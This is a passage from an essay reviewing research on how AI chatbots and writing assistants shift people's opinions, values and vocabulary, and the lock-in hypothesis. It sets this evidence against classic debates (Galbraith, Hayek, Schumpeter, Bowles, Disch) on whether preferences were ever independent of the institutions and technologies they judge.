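The trials measured AI's total effect on people's ratings of policies and candidates, and those ratings reflect both beliefs and values. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that AI changed the ratings by changing beliefs. In the contest with the debaters, the average number of checkable claims in each group predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell further than their ratings of its warmth or of how much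 they had enjoyed the conversation.

Listeners could not reliably tell which claims were true. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. So the trials cannot show how much of the effect would remain if people learned which claims were false.

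These trials don't rule out the possibility that AI can change people's values. Researchers mostly told the models to argue with information, so the trials provide little evidence of how far a system could change what people care about if its operator set out to do so. Information can also change priorities. Someone who hears twenty true statistics about crime may start to rank crime above housing without believing anything false about either. A better test would have people rank the issues before and after the conversation, and give everyone the main facts from both sides before the final ranking. It would also have to run for much longer than a single conversation, because values may shift through many small influences.

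AI can also change what governments hear without changing anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The two experiments involved 14,779 people, and talking with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

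The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

Officials use petitions to judge how many people want something and how strongly. Campaigners have always tried to get their supporters to act, but if only one side has a chatbot that can talk to all its sympathisers at once, the count will exaggerate the difference in support between the two sides, even though everyone who signed agrees with the petition.

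## Do many small changes add up to a changed society?

When chatbots move individual people's views by a few points, those changes can shift an electorate or a market only if they last at least until the next vote or purchase. They also have to point the same way, because if half of a town moves two points towards the evening buses and the other half moves two points away, average support stays the same. And rival influences, such as another model, a newspaper or a sceptical friend, must not cancel them out. Current AI models lean the same way on many subjects. But most of the changes researchers have measured in people fade, and there is little evidence so far that people's opinions are converging.

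### Do the changes last?

Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect about 40% of a conversation's effect a month later in the trials on 707 political issues, but only 14% after five to ten months in the contest with debaters. Changes in mood fade faster. When a browser extension moved hostile posts further down people's X feeds, they felt about five points less angry while scrolling, but *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found no significant difference after the experiment ended.

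Fading matters less if the influence is repeated. As an invented example, suppose a voter asks an assistant about politics once a month, each conversation moves her one point, and 40% of any shift survives until the next conversation. Her total shift levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. If 90% survived, it would level off at 10. This assumes that the twentieth conversation moves her as much as the first, which is doubtful, since she will have heard most of the arguments by then.

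Changes in values might last longer than changes in opinions about a policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present about two weeks later, but only 47 people, most of them young, completed the follow-up. The feed experiment on X moved opinions on current issues but not party allegiance. The University of St.Gallen suggested that deeper political identities may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

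Spoken language provides a much longer record. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", in unscripted podcast conversations up to April 2026. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used other words whose use had previously followed a similar trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the estimate.

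By then "delve" had become a well-known sign of AI writing, so speakers may have been avoiding it. OpenAI's newer models had also largely stopped using it, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels. If avoidance explains much of the fall, people can reverse an influence once they recognise it. But they seldom recognise it unaided. Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When these people later described new pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed the pattern.

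### Do the models push the same way?

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's meaning. Software rather than human readers scored how favourable each post was to its topic. Despite those instructions, one of Google's Gemma models made the posts it improved more favourable on every topic except atheism. Models from the other families mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because companies train them on much the same internet text.

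Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used more than 10,000 human readers. About 1,500 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political issues, then received AI versions that they could edit. Readers who did not know which was which rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme, by 4.5 points. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT had similar effects. Across the 29 qualities that readers rated, no two models significantly distorted the same rating in opposite directions.

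However, if left-wing and right-wing writers both seem more extreme, the average political position they appear to hold may not move at all. The assistants did make writers seem more alike on most of those qualities, partly because they changed the weaker paragraphs most. For example, people who wrote hesitantly came across as much more confident with AI, while those who already sounded confident barely changed.

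There is a similar dispute about ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests and that this may make their users' ideas more alike. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest contained dozens of other images, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

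Their more serious objection is that any two answers to the same question share a subject and a format, so they will look alike when compared with answers to different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas already passed the similarity threshold used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Pairs from the original study still passed it two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers, and if a hundred people were asked for a metaphor about time, many of them might well choose a river too.

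*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites controlled studies in which AI improved individuals' stories or ideas but made them less varied across the group. In the experiment where people wrote about social media, *Reactive Writers* found that those with a favourable assistant wrote more about global connection, and those with a critical one wrote more about addiction and loneliness. Each group covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. Similar models do not automatically make people similar, and whether this effect would narrow a whole society's debate depends on how many people use assistants that lean the same way.

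The podcast evidence shows people picking up ChatGPT's words, but this is not yet convergence. Convergence also requires the alternatives to become less varied, as *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out, and Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT avoids. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but notes that models may have amplified words that were already spreading. Yakura and colleagues tested for this by pretending that ChatGPT had launched in earlier months, and the rise appeared only when the period they analyzed reached the real launch.

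Users also influence models. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in real conversations, ChatGPT adjusted its style to its users about twice as much as they adjusted to it. Users adjusted to ChatGPT about as much as people adjust to each other.

### The lock-in hypothesis

If models learn from people and people learn from models, a small bias could reinforce itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this feedback loop. Developers train a model on what people write and prefer. Users absorb some of the views in the model's output, and their messages and ratings help to train the next model, whose output presents those views to users again with added authority. The paper calls it "lock-in" when one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant.

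Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users who all try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps taking noisy measurements, reports a best guess to the AI, and receives the AI's summary of everyone's guesses. The mistake is that users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier reports. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each user's report, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the AI, where 1 means as much as their own belief. The group locks in a false answer if

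$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

When one user gains a unit of confidence, the AI gives it weight λ₁ and passes it to N − 1 users, who each give it weight λ₂, so (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units come back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, exactly one unit returns. With both weights at 0.2, four units return, and each further trip multiplies them by four again. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the group soon becomes too sure of its early, partly accidental guess for any measurement to correct it. At or below the threshold of one unit, the measurements eventually lead everyone to the right number.

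A million users would not necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, as Qiu and colleagues note. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion also work against lock-in. The theorem is about beliefs on questions that have a true answer. A resident's wish for evening buses is not an estimate of anything, so the theorem applies to preferences only by analogy.

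Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had received all their opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. But agreement was much easier to reach than it would be among real people, because one model played everyone, was told how far to trust the authority, and received no outside news.

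The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart they were. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. These became less varied among GPT-4 users during the year but more varied among GPT-3.5 users.

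The more suggestive result comes from the three dates when the site switched to an updated model. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster after each switch, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the decline sped up all three times. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures Qiu and colleagues tried pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

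This is weak evidence for lock-in. With only three dates in one year, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and people may bring different tasks to a new version. The measure records which subjects people raise, not which side they take, so a user who changed her mind about abortion would not affect it. The data also don't show that the updated models had absorbed opinions shaped by earlier models, as a feedback loop would require. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are unsure why variety dropped. They propose randomised trials, which AI companies are best placed to run.

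### AI as an editor between people

A bias can also grow without any retraining if AI edits what people say to each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with an original opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions they see in other people's posts. The change is that an AI edits the posts first, moving each one part of the way towards a position of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, then

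$$\text{new average} = s \times \text{original average} + (1-s) \times \text{average after editing}$$

where s is stubbornness, the weight people keep on their original opinion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average support for a policy is 40 out of 100 and that the AI moves every post 10% of the way towards 80. One round of editing adds 4 points. People then read the edited posts, shift their views, and write new posts that the AI edits again, until the average settles. If s is 0.2, it settles at 51.4, so a bias of 4 points has become a shift of 11.4 and turned a minority position into a majority one. If s is 0.6, it settles at 42.5, a shift of only 2.5 points, which is less than the original bias. With edits of this size, the bias grows only if s is below about 0.47, meaning that people give more weight to what they read than to what they first thought.

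In the invented feed described earlier, friends helped pull users back towards their old wants, but here they pass the bias on because the AI has edited their posts too.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the bias they had measured in Gemma. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest figure among the settings they tried. The shift was biggest when people were not very stubborn and opinion was almost evenly split, with the AI favouring the smaller side. The simulation assumes that people who adopt the AI use it for every post and that no other model or outside event intervenes.

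No people took part in that study, but experiments by Röttger and colleagues test two of the steps it assumes. Writers mostly accepted what the AI gave them. They edited only 23% of its paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred its version to their own 63% of the time. The AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones did. Neither result shows that the effect spreads from reader to reader, which is where the growth would come from.

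Röttger and colleagues also found that writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Selecting less distorted drafts cut the effect by more than half, but it also made the writing seem less confident and clear, and the share who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A company that followed its customers' choices would therefore keep the distortion, even though customers say they don't want it.

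### What might cancel the push

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that models disagree even within one company's family, and that a model's leanings can vary by issue. For example, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the chatbot Grok, on 78 old posts about abortion. Most of Grok's explanatory claims about pro-life posts supported the post, compared with 35% for pro-choice posts. The difference came mainly from one line in X's instructions, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

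Grok and Gemma lean in opposite directions, so their effects on users might cancel out in a national average. But everyone who uses the same platform meets the same lean. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) likewise found that X's feed amplified right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, which personalisation would not explain. The effects would therefore cancel out only if people used several services or if rival services had similar reach.

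A personalised assistant that flatters everyone pushes each user further towards the opinion they already hold, which leaves the average roughly unchanged and may stop opinions from converging. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, an assistant with a single user still produces lock-in if λ₁λ₂ is above 1. This condition is demanding because it requires at least one of the two to trust the other more than itself. An assistant that learns nearly everything it knows about a subject from its user could plausibly trust the user that much.

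Some people also distrust AI, and others reject its advice after seeing it make mistakes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite evidence of this, as well as evidence that people sometimes follow advice more closely when they think an algorithm produced it. They conclude that convergence is not inevitable and depends on measurable factors, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on them. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that, in simulated discussions, a language model instructed to be neutral pulled like-minded groups back from the more extreme views they were drifting towards. But if one such model advised everybody, it would also push them all in the same direction, towards the middle.

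### A close election

Even a small push that survives all this could decide an election. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people vote and party A leads party B by 50.5% to 49.5%. Every voter rates B from 0 to 100 and votes for it if the rating is above 50. Only 5% of voters have ratings between 45 and 55, spread evenly, and the rest are firmly for one party or the other.

Now AI raises everyone's rating of B by two points. Only the 100,000 voters who had rated B between 48 and 50, 1% of the electorate, change sides. B wins 50.5% to 49.5%, although 99% of people voted as they would have anyway. A one-point rise would have produced a tie.

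The election result has changed, but the feedback still works because almost everyone judges the parties by the same standards as before. If the new government cuts the evening buses and 3% of all voters switch from it to party A, it loses the next election despite the help from AI.

A push that favoured the same party every time would be more serious. Suppose B's share of the vote varies around 50% between elections, with a standard deviation of three points. Permanently adding one percentage point to its share would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 63%, and adding two would raise it to about 75%. That is a large and unfair advantage, but B would still lose at least a quarter of the time, and A could try to win back the lost voters by changing its policies.

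Markets have no 50% line at which a small shift changes the outcome. A bakery that gains 2% more customers because AI has changed their tastes sells about 2% more bread, and its other customers still leave if the bread goes stale. In the invented feed, a lasting two-point shift in what users want would let the operator move the feed from 25 to 26.5, but users' dissatisfaction would fall only from 25 to 24.5, so the operator would hear almost as many complaints as before.

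## Were the preferences of consumers and voters ever independent?

Consumers and voters have never formed their preferences independently of the markets and governments that those preferences are supposed to correct. Economists and political theorists debated this long before recommender systems existed, and several defended markets or elections anyway. Their defences rest partly on facts about persuasion, such as that rival persuaders counteract each other and that friends influence people more than advertisers do. If AI makes those facts less true, the problem changes because these defences become weaker.

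### Production that creates its own demand

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the usual economic case for producing more. Economists treated people's wants as given, and counted higher production as a benefit because it satisfied more of them. Galbraith thought this case fails if production also creates the wants. He imagined demons that attack a man every morning and make him crave sometimes silk shirts and sometimes chamber pots. Finding him a shirt helps him, however odd the craving. But if he bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

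Galbraith objected to counting the satisfaction of wants as a benefit when the same process had created them, whether or not those wants were strange or frivolous. He thought the process creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising. He put total advertising spending in 1956 at about $10 billion, rising by more than $1 billion a year, though he acknowledged that some of it was not spent on creating wants.

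He concluded that higher production doesn't necessarily make people better off, because the extra goods may only be meeting extra wants. He also made a stronger claim, that wants advertisers can create are not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist who championed free markets, replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepted that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and thought the innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately teach children to like them, even using authors to do it. If wants created by production had little value, he argued, then literature and all the other arts would have little value too.

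This refutes the stronger conclusion, because a learned want can matter a great deal to the person who has it, but the weaker conclusion still holds. If the bakery makes its bread sweeter every year, rising sales don't prove that the bread has improved. Likewise, readers' satisfaction doesn't by itself prove that novels were worth writing. Hayek didn't need such proof because his readers already valued novels, but people have no such settled judgment about a new product.

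Hayek also argued that no producer can determine what people want. Galbraith had written that wants "depend on" production, a phrase that blurs the difference between influencing a result and controlling it. According to Hayek, every producer tries to shape consumers' wants, but success also depends on other producers and many other influences. Even someone who heard from only one producer would soon see what other people chose, and Hayek thought their example much more powerful. He conceded that if a producer could determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

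That concession still leaves room for sellers to shape what people want. Rival sellers cancel each other out only where they disagree. An advert for rye bread works against an advert for white, but both encourage people to spend money in bakeries, and neither encourages them to pay for evening buses. Galbraith's book was about that choice between more private goods and more public services, which the argument about rival sellers does not settle. Sellers can also change wants substantially without determining them. The operator of the invented feed never determined anyone's wants, since friends and old habits kept pulling users back, but those wants still moved 43 points towards whatever earned the operator most. And the example of other people is a safeguard only if they have escaped the same pressure. Hayek himself noticed that consumers persuaded by a producer go on to influence others.

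### Voters with a manufactured will

The economist Joseph Schumpeter had already made a harsher case about voters in his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he describes a theory in which the people decide issues by electing representatives to carry out their will. This only works if the people already have a will, which means each citizen must know what he wants, interpret the facts correctly and draw sensible conclusions, without pressure groups or propaganda doing it for him.

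Schumpeter thought people rarely come close to having independent preferences in national politics. They put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, where players suffer at once for their mistakes and everyone can see who made them. He argued that groups with an interest in the outcome can therefore shape and, within wide limits, even create what the public wants, which he called "not a genuine but a manufactured will".

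He was more optimistic about shoppers. Producers may have helped to create the desire for shoes, but people who wear shoes every day find out which ones they like. A picture of a pretty girl cannot sustain the sales of a bad cigarette forever. Voters can seldom try out a policy easily and then change their minds, and even when they can, its effects are hard to interpret. Schumpeter made partial exceptions for local affairs and for measures that directly affect voters' pockets. In such cases voters can experience the results much as shoppers do, for example when the council cancels a bus they use.

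The cigarette turned out to be a poor example. Smokers could taste a bad one, but for decades their own experience did not warn them about lung cancer. Schumpeter himself noted a similar case, in which generations of people suffered from bad hygiene without connecting their illnesses to their habits. Experience also corrects buyers' choices only if their standards stay the same. The customers of the bakery that sweetens its bread eat it every day, and that experience confirms their new taste.

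In a footnote, Schumpeter admits that genuine wants are also the product of past influences, including propaganda, and that it is hard to separate them from manufactured ones. He treats a want as genuine if it does not depend on anyone's current attempt to create it. By that standard, a taste that someone picked up from a feed five years ago could be genuine today.

Schumpeter still saw a role for elections. He redefined democracy as a method by which politicians gain the power to decide by competing for votes. Voters choose and evict governments, and the theory no longer assumes that they hold a definite opinion on every issue, so it still works if wants are manufactured. It also leaves room for genuine wants, such as the wish of unemployed people for benefits, which may lie dormant for decades until a politician seeking votes takes them up. Where anyone may compete for power, there will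 usually be a good deal of free discussion and a free press.

His defence did not depend on elections giving people what they want. He thought that Napoleon, as a dictator, had reached a religious settlement in France that most people welcomed and that democratic politics would probably have blocked. Competition adds a way to remove a government, and it gives rivals a reason to attack the government's account of events. It offers less protection if all the rivals push public opinion the same way.

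### Institutions that raise their own supporters

The economist Samuel Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that markets and other institutions shape people's preferences even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Preferences are endogenous when people use them to judge the same economy, institutions or technology that helped form them. Most economists had assumed that preferences were not formed this way, much as Thomas Hobbes did when he imagined men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, already fully grown.

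Bowles uses "preferences" broadly, to include values, habits and tastes. To separate a changed preference from a response to incentives, he asks whether it carries over into other situations. Someone who haggles at a market because haggling pays there has not necessarily changed, but someone who then starts haggling with her friends probably has. He describes five ways in which institutions can have this effect:

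- They frame choices, so that people choose differently from the same options when they meet them in a market.
- They reward people in ways that can change their motives, for instance by replacing the satisfaction of doing a job well with pay.
- They affect which norms are worth following. A reputation for honesty is worth more among people who will meet again.
- They set the tasks that people do all day, which shape their values as well as their skills.
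- They change how children learn values, and from whom.

Bowles admits that little of the evidence would convince a determined sceptic. In one experiment he cites, Breer and Locke gave people group tasks for less than four hours and found changes in attitudes that the tasks had never mentioned, including abstract values about the individual and society. In a field study, Edgerton found that farmers in tribes of mostly herders valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in farming tribes, so people seem to absorb values from how those around them make a living. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005) reports a later experiment in which anonymity and market competition both made people less concerned for others.

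A preference can spread even though it leaves people worse off. Bowles shows this with a model of two competing traits, which could be driving and taking the bus. Let p be the share of people who drive, and let b stand for how well off each habit leaves a person. The rate at which drivers pass on their habit is

$$r = \alpha\sigma(p - k) + (1 - \alpha)(b_{\text{drive}} - b_{\text{bus}}) + 1$$

and driving spreads when r is above 1. The first term is conformity, which favours driving once its share exceeds k. The number σ sets how strong that pull is, and α sets how much conformity counts against the benefits in the second term.

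Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, σ is 1 and k is 0.5, and that driving always leaves people 0.2 worse off than taking the bus. Driving then spreads to everyone if more than 70% of people already drive, and dies out if fewer do. In a town that starts at 80%, everybody ends up driving, though they would all have been better off on the bus. To see this, we need a measure of how well off people are that is separate from what they have come to prefer.

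Welfare economics usually has no such measure. It judges policies and institutions by how well they satisfy people's preferences. For example, one town might keep its evening buses while another builds wide roads instead. People raised in the first town rate life with buses at 8 out of 10 and life with cars at 5, and people raised in the second give the opposite ratings. Each town would vote to keep what it has, because switching would lower its rating by three points. Judging by preferences therefore favours what each town already has, but it gives no reason to choose one town over the other for a child who has yet to grow up in either.

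Germany's division offers evidence on whether a political system shapes what voters want. As Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) explain, the Communist state in the East intervened and redistributed far more than the West German state did, from the end of the war until reunification in 1990. The published version of their study, *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)* (2007), found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans, and that the difference was largest among older people. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap to close within one or two generations. But *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification, that convergence was slowing, and that people born after reunification seemed to be inheriting the difference.

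NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledging that the cause could be indoctrination in schools or just familiarity with a large state. Either way, comparing how satisfied the two populations are with their welfare system would partly measure how each system had shaped the people judging it.

Bowles concludes that the public has an interest in how people acquire their preferences, because preferences affect others in ways that no contract covers, as when a norm of generosity benefits strangers or a taste for smoking harms them. That interest extends even to purchases that both sides freely agree to. He recognises that a welfare economics built on this idea would have to confront liberals' reluctance to rank some ends above others, and he does not offer a ranking himself.

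### Representatives who shape the people they represent

Political scientists face a version of the same difficulty. They expect a democracy to respond to its citizens' preferences, but their own research finds that those preferences depend on context. Disch, a political theorist at the University of Michigan, calls this the dilemma of democratic competence in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). Disch thinks the fault lies in the expectation, though one could instead conclude that mass politics is defective.

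Disch argues in *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* that representatives help to form the preferences they represent. She draws on research which found that political groups take shape and define their interests in response to messages and proposals from above. Suppose nurses, bar staff and students each complain about the lack of late buses, without thinking they have anything in common. A councillor starts to campaign for "the night-time town", and the three groups begin to see themselves as one and to want better street lighting and late childcare as well as buses. The campaign helped to form this wider demand, though the lack of buses was a problem before it began.

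If all representation works like this, a system is not undemocratic merely because a leader shaped what people want. Disch judges the legitimacy of a political system as a whole by what she calls reflexivity. Roughly, people must be able to challenge how representatives portray them and their interests, and the system must encourage such challenges, but nobody's preferences have to be free of influence. For example, a nurse could object that the campaign speaks for students and ignores her, a rival councillor could take up the complaint, and the group could come to want something else.

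This is a stricter standard for democracy than Schumpeter's, because a country could hold competitive elections in which every party gives the same account of what voters need. But people challenge only what they object to, so a group that had fully adopted its leader's view of its interests would be as quiet as one that had examined that view and agreed with it.

### What AI would have to change

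These defences of markets and elections don't require preferences to be independent. They rely on rival persuaders, direct experience, the example of other people, and the ability to object. Advertising, broadcasting and schooling have already weakened all four, so AI creates a new problem only if it weakens them further. It might do so through personal targeting, continuous testing, intimacy with its users, or the small number of companies that supply it.

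Targeting looks like the weakest candidate. Broadcasters send everyone the same programme and advertisers have traditionally aimed at groups, but salesmen and teachers have always fitted what they say to the person in front of them. AI makes this much cheaper, yet giving chatbots personal information made them barely more persuasive in the large political trials. Targeting may matter more because it hides influence from everyone else. Thousands of people could see a misleading television advert and complain about it, but only the user sees what her assistant told her, so it is harder to contest. But if her friends have each been influenced in a different direction, their example can still counteract the influence on her.

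Testing is old too. Mail-order firms compared adverts by counting returned coupons a century ago, and broadcasters have long followed audience ratings. Schools change their curricula far more slowly. AI companies can test faster than advertisers or broadcasters and in finer detail, and can have a chatbot choose between draft replies during a conversation. An advertising agency had to think of an advert before testing it, whereas training can find an approach that nobody had thought of. But choosing between draft replies added only about two points to the effect of openly available models in the persuasion trials, and competitors can do it too.

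The intimacy of AI companions is a stronger argument, because it affects the safeguard that Hayek thought most powerful. Bowles cites studies in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food or soap. He also quotes the linguist William Labov, who found that people in Philadelphia picked up their basic way of speaking from friends and rivals rather than from teachers or radio announcers. Advertisers and broadcasters therefore had to reach people largely through other people. An AI companion that someone talks to every night can influence them more as a friend does than as a broadcaster does.

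People pick up chatbots' words without noticing, which is some evidence that chatbots have this kind of influence, though copying a word is a much smaller change than acquiring an accent, let alone a value. Bowles argues that a lasting relationship gives one party both the motive and the means to shape what the other wants, which is another reason to take intimacy seriously. His example is a firm that employs people for life. A grocer who sells a stranger an apple has little opportunity to do this, but a company with a companion app may deal with the same person for years.

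Having few suppliers is the least new of the four. Many countries once had a single broadcaster, and Bowles describes universal schooling as taking children's education away from their families and centralising it to an unprecedented degree. AI models from different companies mostly lean the same way, so having rivals protects people less, but a state that runs every school and broadcaster within people's reach has no rivals. East Germany did not have that much control, because most of its people could also receive West German television and radio. Four decades of Communist rule had a lasting effect on what they wanted from government, but they still brought the government down in 1989.

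Concentrated influence would be more worrying if it were also intimate. Until now, the people closest to someone have mostly been parents, friends and workmates, who influence them in different directions and answer to no central authority. Centrally controlled influences such as broadcasting have been more distant. Schooling comes closest to combining the two, since a teacher knows her pupils and a ministry may write the curriculum. But pupils have many teachers and eventually leave, and a school earns nothing if former pupils want to come back. A company whose AI companion was the closest confidant of half a country would combine a teacher's closeness with a ministry's reach, and it would profit if its customers came to want more of the product. It would be much closer to the producer Hayek thought did not exist, one that could dictate consumers' wants. The month-long trial found a modest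 rise in demand for AI companionship, which is a real influence but far from determining what people want.

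## Does social shaping of technology presuppose independent preferences?

People can shape a technology even if it helped to form what they want, but to correct it they need some standard of judgement that it does not control. Historians and sociologists worked on this problem long before recommender systems, by studying bicycles, farm cars and school computers. Many of them hold that society shapes technology. If AI also shapes people, it is not obvious what is shaping the technology, or whether this view is a good reason to expect people to keep AI under control.

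### Technological determinism and its rival

Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want, and then remakes society to fit. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner calls this view naive. He considers it a useful corrective to argue that what matters is the social or economic system around a device.

EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, a reference article, describes an everyday version of the opposing view, in which society's desires drive invention. On this view, companies develop drugs because people want treatments, and nobody falls ill because a drug exists. Drugs fit this view well because the illness comes first, but cars fit it less well. *The Road to Autopia* quotes a working-class mother of nine in 1920s America who would "rather do without clothes than give up the car". People had always wanted to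 get around, but nobody in 1880 could have felt that way about a car.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman popularised the name "social shaping" with their 1985 collection *The Social Shaping of Technology*. They accepted that technology affects society, but asked what had shaped the technology. In one chapter, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan asks why American kitchens have electric refrigerators, which hum, rather than gas ones, which ran silently. Her answer is mostly that General Electric and other makers of electric refrigerators had far more money to develop and advertise their machines than the makers of gas refrigerators did.

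In their 1996 review of this research, Robin Williams and David Edge described technical development as a series of choices that were not necessarily conscious. Different social pressures could have produced a different design at each point, though some early choices become very hard to reverse.

This work is mainly an attack on determinism's first claim. The argument that AI breaks feedback depends only on a mild version of the second. A feed's design isn't inevitable, because a company chooses it for its own reasons, but the feed can still change what its users want. So someone can reject technological determinism altogether and still worry that AI breaks feedback.

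### How the bicycle settled down

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, used the bicycle to set out the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach. It starts by identifying the relevant social groups, each made up of people who see a technology in the same way. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, or penny-farthing, one group was young men "of means and nerve" who rode for sport, and another was women. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday.

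SCOT's term for such differences is interpretive flexibility, meaning that one machine can be different things to different groups. To the young men, the high-wheeler was fast and daring. According to Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, women and older men who wanted transport saw it as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. The first view encouraged makers to build even larger wheels, and the second to build lower ones. Pinch and Bijker describe the safety bicycle as the result of a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898. By the end, everyone took for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

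SCOT's term for this settling is "closure". *The Social Construction of Technology* explains that design stops when the relevant groups accept that the technology works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense. For example, UMSL's course notes, *The Social Construction*, explain that Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, and few people liked the look of the tyre. It won them over because it made bicycles faster.

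Those cyclists changed their belief about the air tyre, but they had wanted speed all along. Pinch and Bijker also allow for standards to change. High-wheeled bicycles were hard to ride in long skirts, and one possible solution Pinch and Bijker list is a change in attitudes towards women wearing trousers. In their scheme, a change in either the bicycle or the public's views can solve a conflict.

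### The case that shaping needs independent preferences

The difficulty for social shaping can be put in three steps:

1. Groups shape a technology according to their interests.
2. The technology forms those interests.
3. So the technology shapes itself, with people as the go-between.

Suppose that riding high-wheelers gave young men their taste for speed, and that this taste led makers to build higher wheels. The young men would have shaped the bicycle, but saying so would add little to a technological determinist's explanation that high wheels led to higher ones. For the groups' interests to explain the design, they seem to need an origin other than the bicycle itself.

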